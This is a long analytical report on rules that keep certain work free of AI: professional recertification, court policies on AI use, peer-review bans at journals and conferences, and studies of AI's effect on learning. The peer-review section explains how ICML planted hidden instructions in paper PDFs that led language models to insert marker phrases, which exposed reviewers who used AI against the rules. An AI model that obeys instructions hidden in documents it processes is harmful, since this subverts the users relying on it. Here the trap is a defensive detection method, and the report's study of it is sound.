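Ofqual is about to change this coursework, but it makes a similar case for its value. It tells teachers that people in an AI-enabled workplace will need enough knowledge to think critically about "what the AI is doing", and that pupils build this knowledge by finding their own material and working through problems.

How much pupils would lose if the essay were replaced depends on how many still write their own. If most do, the honest majority would lose useful practice to stop a minority cheating. If most already leave the writing to AI, that practice has largely gone, and pupils gain marks by hiding their use of AI. Ofqual could find out more by questioning a random sample of pupils about their essays, without penalising those who couldn't explain them.

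### Does anyone test the skill again?

Accountants practise for years to pass their licensing exams but, like most licensed professionals, never have to sit them again once they qualify. ACCA members must complete professional development every year, usually through courses, reading and relevant work, and American states generally renew doctors' licences on similar terms. Attending a course does not show that an accountant can still read a set of accounts without help.

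Airline pilots, who take regular simulator checks, are the best-known exception. In medicine, the American Board of Internal Medicine retests the specialists it certifies. Certification is separate from the licence to practise, but many hospitals expect it. To stay certified, a doctor can either take an exam at a test centre every ten years or answer 30 questions online each quarter in a five-year cycle, with about four minutes per question.

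Neither option tests doctors entirely unaided. Doctors who choose the quarterly questions may look things up but may not ask another person, and even the ten-year exam allows an online medical reference. Allowing references is reasonable if the board wants to know how a doctor performs in an ordinary clinic, where they are always available. It is less useful for finding out whether the doctor would notice that an AI system had missed a diagnosis.

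The quarterly questions probably keep doctors' knowledge fresher, because they are frequent and doctors learn the answers as they go. But doctors answer them at home, where ACCA has decided it can no longer police its own exams. The ten-year exam is much easier to secure, but a skill can fade in the decade between exams.

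## What do courts keep for human judgment?

Courts set rules on AI use for lawyers, witnesses and judges. Lawyers can usually use AI if they check its work, although some judges are much stricter. Judges face tighter limits, at least in the written rules, because courts generally hold that a person has to make the decision.

### Advocates

In November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held a hearing in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, an employment case in a federal court in Illinois. Each time she asked the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, a question, he typed on his phone and read out an answer. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he first explained he was writing notes into a "system" that pulled up his record. When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he admitted it. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

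In an order of 30 November, Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" (Davis, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, 2026). She had seen no sign that he paused to check whether the answers were accurate or helped his client. She did not sanction him, and he told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. But she changed her court's guidelines to bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). She also added a footnote with instructions for "any AI agent reading this order". The law professor Eugene Volokh was unsure whether the note would affect any AI program (Reason, *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"*, 2026).

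The rule resembles a closed-book exam. Lawyers can prepare with a chatbot for weeks but have to answer the judge's questions alone, so they have good reason to learn the record. A judge can see a lawyer typing on a phone, but the smart glasses that worry exam boards would be harder to spot in a courtroom too.

A federal judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio bans AI in the preparation of any filing, with penalties up to dismissal of the lawsuit. The ban, set out in the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and ordinary ones such as Google. Both have since added generative AI, so it is hard to tell what the exemption covers. Jonathan Greenberg, a magistrate judge in the same district, has extended a similar ban to the AI overviews that appear in search results. Judges cannot see how lawyers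 prepare their filings, so enforcing either ban depends on lawyers being honest or on somebody noticing a mistake made by the AI.

AI has introduced many errors into court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In October 2025, eight invented quotations cost a party in Quebec's Specter Aviation case $5,000, according to *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025). In September 2026, a federal judge in Florida called a medical marijuana company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" (*Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse*, Law360).

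Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, tracks court decisions of this kind, according to the trade magazine Canadian Lawyer. His tracker can include an invented case only if someone looked it up and the court wrote about it, so it will miss some. A rising count could also reflect better detection, as with the exam boards' malpractice figures.

Lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Asking lawyers to verify AI output therefore adds little to their existing duties, and it leaves them free to let AI do the research and drafting as long as the result is right.

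### Witnesses and evidence

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, restricts AI in evidence more than in argument. Its practice note on generative AI, which took effect in February 2025, forbids using AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references. These documents must also state that AI was not used to generate their content. Expert witnesses need the court's permission to draft a report with AI.

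The court wants to hear what the witness knows. A chatbot that tidies up an account may add a detail the witness never saw or turn a guess into a certainty, and the witness may then come to believe it. Lawyers were drafting affidavits for their clients long before AI, so the words were often not the witness's own, but the lawyer had to ask the witness what happened.

Keeping AI out of ordinary witnesses' evidence has little to do with preserving skill, since remembering an event such as a car crash isn't something they need to practise. Experts are different, because the court relies on their professional judgement. A forensic accountant who let AI form the opinion in a report might be unable to defend it under cross-examination.

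US federal courts have no national rule like this. Their main published proposal, from August 2025, was about reliability, and would have required machine output offered as evidence without an expert to explain it to meet the standard for expert testimony. By November 2026, the judiciary was close to shelving its work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Critics feared new burdens on litigators, and nobody could settle how to define AI, since a broad definition might cover ordinary software and a narrow one might miss the next generation of tools.

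The process also usually takes about three years, because a federal rule has to pass through several committees, public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress. Individual judges can act much faster, as Rosenstengel did within weeks of the hearing, but lawyers may then face different rules in neighbouring courtrooms.

### Judges

The chief judges of Quebec's courts signed joint guidelines on 31 August 2026. Under the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding who wins, or drafting any of the analysis in a decision. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, unless that text is a draft judgment.

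A judge may also use AI to make a timeline of facts the judge has already identified, write purely descriptive summaries of testimony, or find information in a particular document. The judge must then check the result against the source.

The chief judges call the guidelines recommendations, although some of the wording on what judges must not do is absolute. An optional checklist at the end includes whether judges worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

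The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a firmer policy for its district courts in July 2025. Judges must never use AI to reach a finding, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Courts must log every use of AI, including the tool and how its output was verified (Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025)). Jhalnia (2025), in *Bench and Bot*, objects that the policy covers district courts but not appellate ones. That does seem the wrong way round, because fewer courts can correct an appellate court's mistake.

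The rules in England and Wales are less strict. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes the main risks, suggests ways to reduce them, and requires any use of AI to be consistent with the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance treats AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges also have an official tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Quebec's chief judges give the lack of an approved tool as one reason for caution, so some of the limits there may loosen when judges get one.

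Other bodies make a similar distinction between helping a judge and deciding the case. Richard Niall, chief justice of Victoria, Australia, wants AI to be "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making", according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent AI output from being binding.

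### Errors in judgments

Quebec's courts had a recent reason to act quickly. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, raising suspicion that the judge had used AI (The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026)). The case went to the Court of Appeal, and the Superior Court declined to comment.

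Two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings in 2025. They later explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. A rule that bound only the judge would not have prevented either failure. Yet only three Canadian courts told Canadian Lawyer that they had rules on how law clerks use generative AI, while 21 courts had guidelines for lawyers and litigants.

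The number of judges who use AI is uncertain. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that nine of 13 judges surveyed before the court's trial of AI tools were already using AI occasionally or regularly, and only one had never used it. These judges had volunteered for the trial, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

It is also difficult to know whether judges obey the rules, because they deliberate in secret. Kerala's logs could help, but they depend on judges and staff recording their own use. Some observers worry that strict rules will lead to "shadow use", in which judges keep using AI but hide it (Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*). An invented citation is now one of the few outward signs that AI helped to write a judgment. As AI tools stop inventing citations, it will become harder to detect when a judge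 has let AI do the reasoning.

### Why a person has to decide

The main argument for human judges is still accountability, which matters more in court than in most jobs because a court can imprison people, take away their children or make them pay money. Judges are rarely liable for damages when they get a case wrong, but a higher court can overturn their rulings. They can also lose their office for serious misconduct, a penalty that can't apply to an AI system because it holds no office.

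Quebec's chief judges go further, announcing in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) that generative AI cannot do the judging "even in part". Accountability alone doesn't justify this position, because a judge could sign a decision that AI had drafted and still face an appeal or discipline for it. The guidelines already make judges responsible for any error and forbid them to blame the tool.

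The courts can rule out the AI draft only if they also claim that people are entitled to the judge's own reasoning. Many litigants would probably agree. But judges in some countries already sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and the public cannot hold a clerk to account either. The courts could reply that a judge can question a clerk about the draft and knows how far to trust the clerk's work. This distinction is reasonable, although it might weaken as judges gain experience with a particular AI tool.

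Quebec's guidelines also rely on the claims that AI does not understand law, only simulates reasoning, and works in largely opaque ways. These are weaker grounds for a lasting rule than accountability. AI may come to analyse cases better than most judges, if it doesn't already, and a litigant can appeal against bad written reasons whoever wrote them.

### Skill as a by-product

In their AI guidelines, Quebec's courts list their aims as protecting judicial independence and other basic values of justice, keeping judges accountable, protecting confidential data and maintaining public confidence. They don't list preserving judges' skill. The guidelines' section on competence is about competence with AI, such as recognising invented material, bias and anchoring. The guidelines don't ask judges to practise legal reasoning without AI, presumably because the chief judges expect them to do it every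 day.

If judges comply with rules that reserve decisions for humans, they will keep practising legal reasoning. A judge who writes dozens of decisions a year without AI gets far more unaided practice than a student preparing for an annual exam. These rules were made for other reasons, but they may preserve more skill than many rules designed for that purpose. Accountability also depends on that skill in practice, since judges who can no longer work through a legal problem are poorly placed to check AI's work or answer for the result.

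The uses that remain allowed could still erode some of that skill. Quebec's guidelines let AI select material descriptively, by reporting who said what and in what order, but leave it to the judge to decide what is relevant or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain because any summary leaves out some testimony, and the tool has to select what to omit. A judge who writes the summary might notice that a witness gave two dates for the same meeting. With an AI summary, the judge might learn of the discrepancy only by checking the recording. The guidelines require that check, but a busy judge may be tempted to skip it.

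Writing is a larger part of the job, and judges in the Superior Court's trial readily accepted help with it. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges had access to nine AI tools, which the court had set up to refuse to draft judgments or summarise long texts. Judges used a writing assistant in 479 of the 893 sessions. In the final survey, 17 of 19 judges said they had used the tools to revise or rephrase text. If judges find the holes in an argument while struggling to put it into words, having AI fix the wording could lead them to miss those holes, as well as lose practice in style. Quebec's later guidelines avoid most of this risk by keeping AI away from draft judgments.

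Some judges in the trial worried about relying on the tools too much. The court's report recommended tracking usage and satisfaction for longer to look for over-reliance and reduced vigilance. But a judge whose reasoning had slipped might still be satisfied with the tools, so the court would also need to test what judges can do without them.

Clerks are probably at greater risk than judges. They are often recent graduates who research the law and prepare drafts for a judge, and the job is partly an apprenticeship. If AI writes the clerk's research memo and the judge then decides alone, the judge is accountable and stays in practice, but the clerk may never learn to do the research. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's account of interviews with a small group of early AI users among judges reports a similar worry about young lawyers' reasoning and writing. These judges preferred to mentor clerks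 in responsible use rather than simply prohibit AI.

### Backlogs and access to justice

Keeping AI out of courts also has drawbacks, especially where people wait years for a hearing. The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about?* reports that India has more than 50 million pending cases and cites an estimate that clearing them would take over 300 years at the current pace. Delhi's courts have tried a system called Adalat AI. Speech-to-text tools can transcribe testimony and judges' dictation, which would save time without taking over any legal reasoning.

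AI can also help judges serve people who have no lawyer. Some early users have it rewrite their rulings in plain language, sometimes at the reading level of an American sixth-grader (about age 11). Others use it for a quick introduction to technical terms before an expert testifies, so that they can ask better questions. Supporters hope judges will use the time they save on paperwork to listen to litigants and explain decisions.

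A total ban on AI in filings hurts people who cannot afford a lawyer most, because a chatbot may be their only legal help. But easier filing can make court backlogs worse. Three judges in Florida warned in September 2026 that AI was producing a "flood of filings that are difficult to navigate", as Wilkins reported.

It is unclear how much time AI would save judges themselves. Two months into the Quebec trial, 13 of 17 judges surveyed reported moderate or significant time savings, but 65% said their workload was unchanged. The Cour supérieure du Québec warns in its guidelines that checking AI output can cancel out the time saved. Judges have the least time for this checking in the courts with the longest queues, where AI could help most.

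The trial produced only slight evidence about dependence. The court withdrew the tools early from one group, and only two of the six who answered the final survey noticed a gap in their work afterwards. They had used the tools for less than 14 weeks and had already learned to do the job without them.

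## What do journals and conferences forbid, and do reviewers comply?

In peer review, researchers in the field look for flaws in a paper and advise a journal or scientific conference on whether to publish it. This resembles overseeing AI more closely than most of the work that institutions keep free of AI, because reviewers have to find mistakes in someone else's work, which may be well written and still wrong. Journals and conferences usually let authors use AI if they disclose it, but many forbid reviewers to let AI judge the paper or to upload the manuscript to an AI tool.

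### Authors

Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, reports that of 50 policies from publishers and learned societies in autumn 2026, 46 barred naming an AI system as an author and 45 required authors to disclose AI use. Publishers are still revising these rules. On 2 December 2026, the medical journal PLOS Medicine explained to authors, reviewers and readers its publisher's latest changes on AI use and disclosure (Routledge, 2026, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*).

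In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, let authors and reviewers use language models, but they had to disclose it and take responsibility for whatever the model wrote. ICLR rejected papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it, and treated invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. It used AI detectors only to pick out papers for its area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise the reviewing, to check. It acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim.

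Few authors seem to disclose AI use. Blake also reports an analysis that found only about 0.1% of 75,172 papers published since 2023 mentioned it. Many of the other authors may not have used AI, or may have used it only for editing that their journal exempts. But by early 2024, authors had used language models to modify an estimated 17.5% of computer science manuscripts, so many probably didn't disclose use that they should have.

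*多家期刊发布AI使用规范* (岳, 2026) reports that several Chinese journals set stricter limits in summer 2026. *Vocational and Technical Education* refuses papers that consist mainly of AI-generated text and forbids authors to use AI to devise the research question, theory or conclusions. *Consumer Economics* forbids AI-led rewriting but lets authors use AI to polish their language if they disclose it. Both journals also forbid editors to let AI replace their own judgement about a paper.

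### Reviewers

Reviewers face tighter rules partly because they handle other people's unpublished work, which *Consumer Economics* forbids them to upload to public AI platforms. The other reason is that authors expect an expert's opinion. The *Journal of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics* requires reviewers to reach their own judgement and write the report themselves.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another of the largest machine-learning conferences, had different rules for each kind of paper in 2026. Main-track reviewers could not share submissions with unapproved language models, according to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook. In the datasets and evaluations track, NeurIPS banned language models and AI agents from reviewing altogether. Reviewers of position papers, which argue for a point of view, had to promise not to write their reviews with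 AI. Someone reviewing for all three tracks could easily have broken a rule by mistake.

University presses have made a much broader promise. In November 2026, seven of them, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched a University Press Charter, which 138 publishers from 31 countries had signed by the time the Association of University Presses (AUPresses, 2026) welcomed it. The charter describes the signatories as sharing a "commitment to scholarship and to the institutions and communities" that sustain it, and they undertake to value quality above volume and keep human judgement at the centre of their work. The founders' announcement, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Society for Scholarly Publishing, 2026), also lists "responsible approaches to artificial intelligence" among the commitments. These commitments are broad enough that two signatories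 could still disagree about whether a reviewer may ask a chatbot for a paper's weak points.

### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether reviewers obey a ban. In November 2025, its organisers surveyed two random samples of past reviewers. In the second survey, 74 of 500 people responded. About 40% of them strongly preferred to review without language models, and about 30% strongly preferred to review with them. About half said that, as authors, they would require reviewers of their papers not to use AI. The organisers therefore offered two policies (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, 2025).

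Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spell-checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to put the paper into a model that would not train on it, ask about unfamiliar concepts, search for related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask the model to summarise the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. ICML recommended that they write down their criticisms and overall judgement outside the model before using it to polish the review.

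ICML assigned reviewers to Policy A only if they had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. A reviewer who wanted their own paper reviewed without AI also had to be willing to follow Policy A. Everyone under Policy A had therefore agreed to the ban, though some may have done so mainly for the sake of their own paper.

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

The organisers added an instruction, hidden from human readers, to the PDF of every submitted paper. It told language models to include two particular phrases in the review. If a review contained both phrases, that was strong evidence that a model had written at least part of it.

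In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported evidence of prohibited LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because it had detected violations in more than half of the reviews each had submitted.

The heaviest penalty was rejection of a paper. ICML required one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer, and rejected the submission if it caught that person. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions, involving 398 reviewers. The other 108 reviewers caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they escaped this penalty. Many co-authors presumably lost a paper because of a review they had never seen.

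Because the penalty was so severe, ICML had to be sure it was not punishing honest reviewers. For each paper it drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. An honest reviewer might use one by coincidence but would be very unlikely to use both. People also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only reporting it.

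ICML's organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000 for the whole set of reviews. This is much stricter than a one-in-10,000 error rate for each review, which would produce about four false accusations among 40,000 honest reviews. Few accusations of AI use rest on evidence this strong. Universities' detectors, for example, rely on the style of a student's essay.

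### How many reviewers broke the rule?

The 795 reviews are a minimum count of violations. Policy A forbade any use of a language model, even to explain a concept, but the hidden instruction could reveal only reviews containing text that a model had written. Models also did not always follow the instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline most did so more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues thought they might have caught only "the most egregious and careless uses". It is more surprising that they caught so many because the method was public for almost the whole reviewing period.

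The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that is not the rate at which Policy A reviewers broke the rule, because the total, which must have been around 80,000, includes reviews under Policy B, where the rule did not apply. If half of all reviews came under Policy A, ICML caught about 2% of them, and if a quarter did, it caught about 4%. The share of reviewers caught would be higher, because each one writes several reviews. If 10,000 people had each written four reviews under Policy A, the 506 caught would be about 5% of them. The organisers' account does not give the number of Policy A reviewers, so the real percentage is unknown.

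About 90% of the reviewers ICML caught were caught in half or fewer of their reviews. Perhaps they wrote their own reviews until a deadline approached, then had a model write the last one or two. They may also have used AI for all their reviews, with the hidden instruction failing in the others.

These figures are better evidence on the first link, that people obey the rule, than the confessions and suspicions that schools and exam boards have. But conditions at ICML were unusually favourable to compliance. The reviewers were professionals who had agreed to the ban, and anyone who wanted to use AI could have asked for Policy B. A conference that imposed the same ban on everyone would probably see more violations. ICML's survey had suggested this, although its organisers warned against relying much on answers to a hypothetical question.

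Most Policy A reviewers may still have complied, but nobody can confirm this from these data because reviewers who complied look the same as those who cheated carefully.

### Do hidden instructions damage trust?

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Auer at first rejected one of his eight assigned papers because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to win a favourable review. He withdrew the rejection when he found hidden instructions in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that the method would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and that reviewers already get too much of the blame for them (*Scientists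 decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for its use there. He said they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews without any effort. The ICML organisers think enforcement protects trust, because authors who asked for a review without AI need to know that the promise will be kept. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that discussing its hidden instructions in detail would make them less effective, and that it was telling reviewers who noticed them not to penalise the paper.

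Auer's objection seems weaker for ICML, whose reviewers had a choice of policy and broke an explicit promise. But his experience shows that the method can harm an honest author if a reviewer mistakes the instruction for the author's attempt to cheat. A conference can reduce this risk by warning reviewers that it may mark papers.

### A detector for position papers

NeurIPS also checked authors in its position paper track, which allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the final text. The track's chairs argued that AI-generated prose can drift from what its authors meant, leaving reviewers to do the checking. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the submissions were run through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages and scores it by the percentage that look AI-generated.

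At the default setting, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. The chairs were surprised and ran several tests. Among 159 papers accepted at another conference in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, none scored 50% or higher. The chairs then split the submissions into shorter passages of about 100 words, which reduces the risk of flagging a long passage because of one AI-written sentence. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

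The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without the usual right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and gave further grounds for suspicion, such as an author with several solo papers. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. The chairs gave authors until 15 June to show that another 123 papers complied with the rule.

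These authors had to supply an online version history, including a draft from before they used AI, and show that the AI had added no new substance. Honest authors who kept their drafts therefore have a better defence than most accused students. NeurIPS expects such records to become standard. It put the burden of proof on authors because it thought reviewers and organisers should not have to bear the consequences of other people's use of AI.

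The evidence is weaker than ICML's. Pangram infers AI use from the text, and the chairs used only ten short passages to test whether it could tell permitted editing from forbidden editing. It classified none of the permitted edits as AI-generated, but ten passages are too few to rule out mistakes on unusual writing. The thresholds were otherwise cautious. Of ten papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test, three scored below 90% with the shorter passages.

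*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) reports that some people consider detection a waste of time because AI-generated text will keep changing to pass as human. It also raises the question of whether someone can express a position without writing any of the sentences. NeurIPS treats this as a practical question, because a reviewer cannot tell whether an author has checked every line and has to spend time on the paper either way.

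### Are AI-assisted reviews worse?

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) covers more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It counts a review as AI-assisted if the vocabulary suggests that more than 15% of the text came from a language model. By that measure, about 27% of ICLR's 2025 reviews were AI-assisted.

When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than other reviewers did on ICLR's ten-point scale, and scored other papers 0.24 points higher. Before they compared reviews this way, the gaps were 0.63 and 0.25, which made AI-assisted reviewers seem to favour AI-assisted papers.

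They then set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. For papers that scored 3 or lower in this review, AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above the remaining human ones. For better papers the gap disappeared. Weak papers were more likely to be AI-assisted, so the AI-assisted reviews' leniency towards all weak papers had looked like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

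This method compares reviews of the same paper by different reviewers. Those who turn to AI may be busier or less sure of the subject, and might have been lenient anyway. To separate the model's effect from the reviewer's, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review papers alone. It gave almost everything a 6 or a 7, so its scores were of little use for telling good papers from bad. Human reviewers with AI help could still tell them apart, which suggests that many were not simply accepting the model's verdict.

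Area chairs also seem to have kept some independence from AI. Almost half of the recommendations they wrote for ICLR 2025 showed signs of AI help. Among papers with similar review scores in 2024 and 2025, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the chair had used AI. But GPT-4o, given the same task, would have accepted only 44 of 230 papers, while the chairs accepted 107.

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared 11,000 reviews by five models with human reviews of the same 1,000 papers. The models were generally too positive and confident, and often missed weaknesses that the human reviewers had noted. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, did much better than most on one measure. Its ratings agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which was not very well. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-5, so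 these results are a poor guide to whether AI-assisted reviews in late 2026 are worse than unaided ones.

AI may also help a hostile reviewer. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* (2026) describes one suspected case. Its author, whom ICML named a Gold Reviewer after a round under Policy B, believes that an AI tool amplified a hostile review of their own paper, but could not be certain.

ICML could provide better evidence. It reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random, partly to compare the outcomes, but does not appear to have published a comparison. Its organisers also declined to judge the quality of the 795 reviews they removed.

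NeurIPS designed a more direct experiment for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work unaided, with a language model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The conference does not appear to have reported results yet. If reviews written with AI prove better, a total ban will be harder to defend on grounds of quality, although authors could still object to having a machine read their work.

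### Does reviewing without AI train reviewers?

ICML said its policies were meant to retain human assessment, accommodate reviewers' existing use of AI, respect authors who do not want a model to read their papers, and protect the integrity of the process. It did not mention keeping reviewers skilled. Critics have also worried mostly about the process. *AI's latest casualty* (2026), written after the ICML rejections, argues that language models let reviewers outsource their judgement without being accountable for it.

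A ban could still train reviewers as a by-product, just as the courts' rules may train judges. Reviewers practise following a long argument, checking whether the evidence supports it and noticing what is missing. Many of the papers they review now contain AI-written text, so reviewers are sometimes already checking AI's work. Peer review therefore fits the third link, that people practise the skill oversight needs, better than an exam essay does.

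But most people review much less often than judges decide cases. Auer had eight NeurIPS papers to review and Atito had four. Researchers may review for several conferences and journals, and they also read critically in their own work. For an experienced researcher, a few reviews without AI probably add little. They could matter more to a doctoral student who has never had to find a paper's flaws alone.

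Reviewers also get limited feedback, so someone can review for years without finding out how many errors they miss. At the large machine-learning conferences, reviewers can read the authors' reply and the other reviews, which may reveal an error they missed. But Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research finding that about three-quarters or more of reviews stay the same after this stage. Agreement with the other reviewers is weak evidence that a review is right, since all of them may have overlooked the same mistake.

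Policy B may preserve most of the useful practice if reviewers follow it, because they still have to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses themselves. They would get less practice in working through unfamiliar mathematics and searching the literature, but might understand the paper better and so criticise it more effectively. The policy is hard to enforce because ICML cannot see whether a reviewer asked a model to explain an equation or to find the error in it. Policy B also allows reviewers to polish their text with AI, so signs of AI in a review don't prove a violation.

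A total ban could also drive volunteer reviewers away. About 40% of reviewers in ICML's surveys said they would be hampered without AI help for their writing and might stop reviewing. Those who remained would have more papers to review and less time for each.

To train its reviewers, a conference would probably have to do more than forbid AI. It could give new reviewers a practice paper with known errors, have them review it unaided, and then tell them what they missed.

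## Do people learn less when AI helps them?

A pupil who solves a page of equations with a chatbot shows what they can do with its help. To find out what the pupil has learned, a teacher has to set more equations without the chatbot, preferably a few days later. Psychologists call the first result performance and the second learning. Even without AI, students can perform well without learning much. A student who rereads a chapter until it feels familiar may do well that evening but remember little of it the next week.

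AI could easily widen the gap. Practice works partly because learners have to recall answers from memory. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites earlier research that found this improves retention more than passive study does. Learners also make mistakes when they practice, and tracing a mistake to its cause teaches them how the thing they are studying works. Handing the task to AI removes both the recall and the mistakes. Learners who do this from the first lesson will probably never acquire the skill, a result known as never-skilling.

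But learners also waste hours stuck on points that a good tutor could clear up in a minute, and AI can be that tutor. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger, so researchers have run experiments.

### Two chatbots in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practised maths with or without GPT-4. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used "GPT Tutor", which gave teacher-designed hints instead of the solution, and a third practised without AI. All of them then took an exam on their own.

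GPT Base, a plain chatbot, raised pupils' grades in practice sessions by 48%, and GPT Tutor, which had safeguards, raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely removed this loss for pupils who had used GPT Tutor. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

The 17% is a shortfall compared with classmates and doesn't mean that pupils forgot maths they already knew. It equals about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to roughly the 42nd percentile. That is a modest loss, but it came from a tool that seemed to be working very well.

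A few design changes in GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but practice grades more than doubled without any comparable gain in the exam. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades would have greatly overestimated how much pupils had learned. Pupils misjudged this too, so their own impressions were not much help either.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skills much closer to those needed for overseeing AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs for them. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

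The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move the median programmer to about the 23rd percentile. AI saved the programmers only about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to check code that AI has written. The gap was largest in debugging and smallest in reading code. This breakdown was exploratory, and each category had only a few of the quiz's 14 questions, so the ranking may differ in a larger trial.

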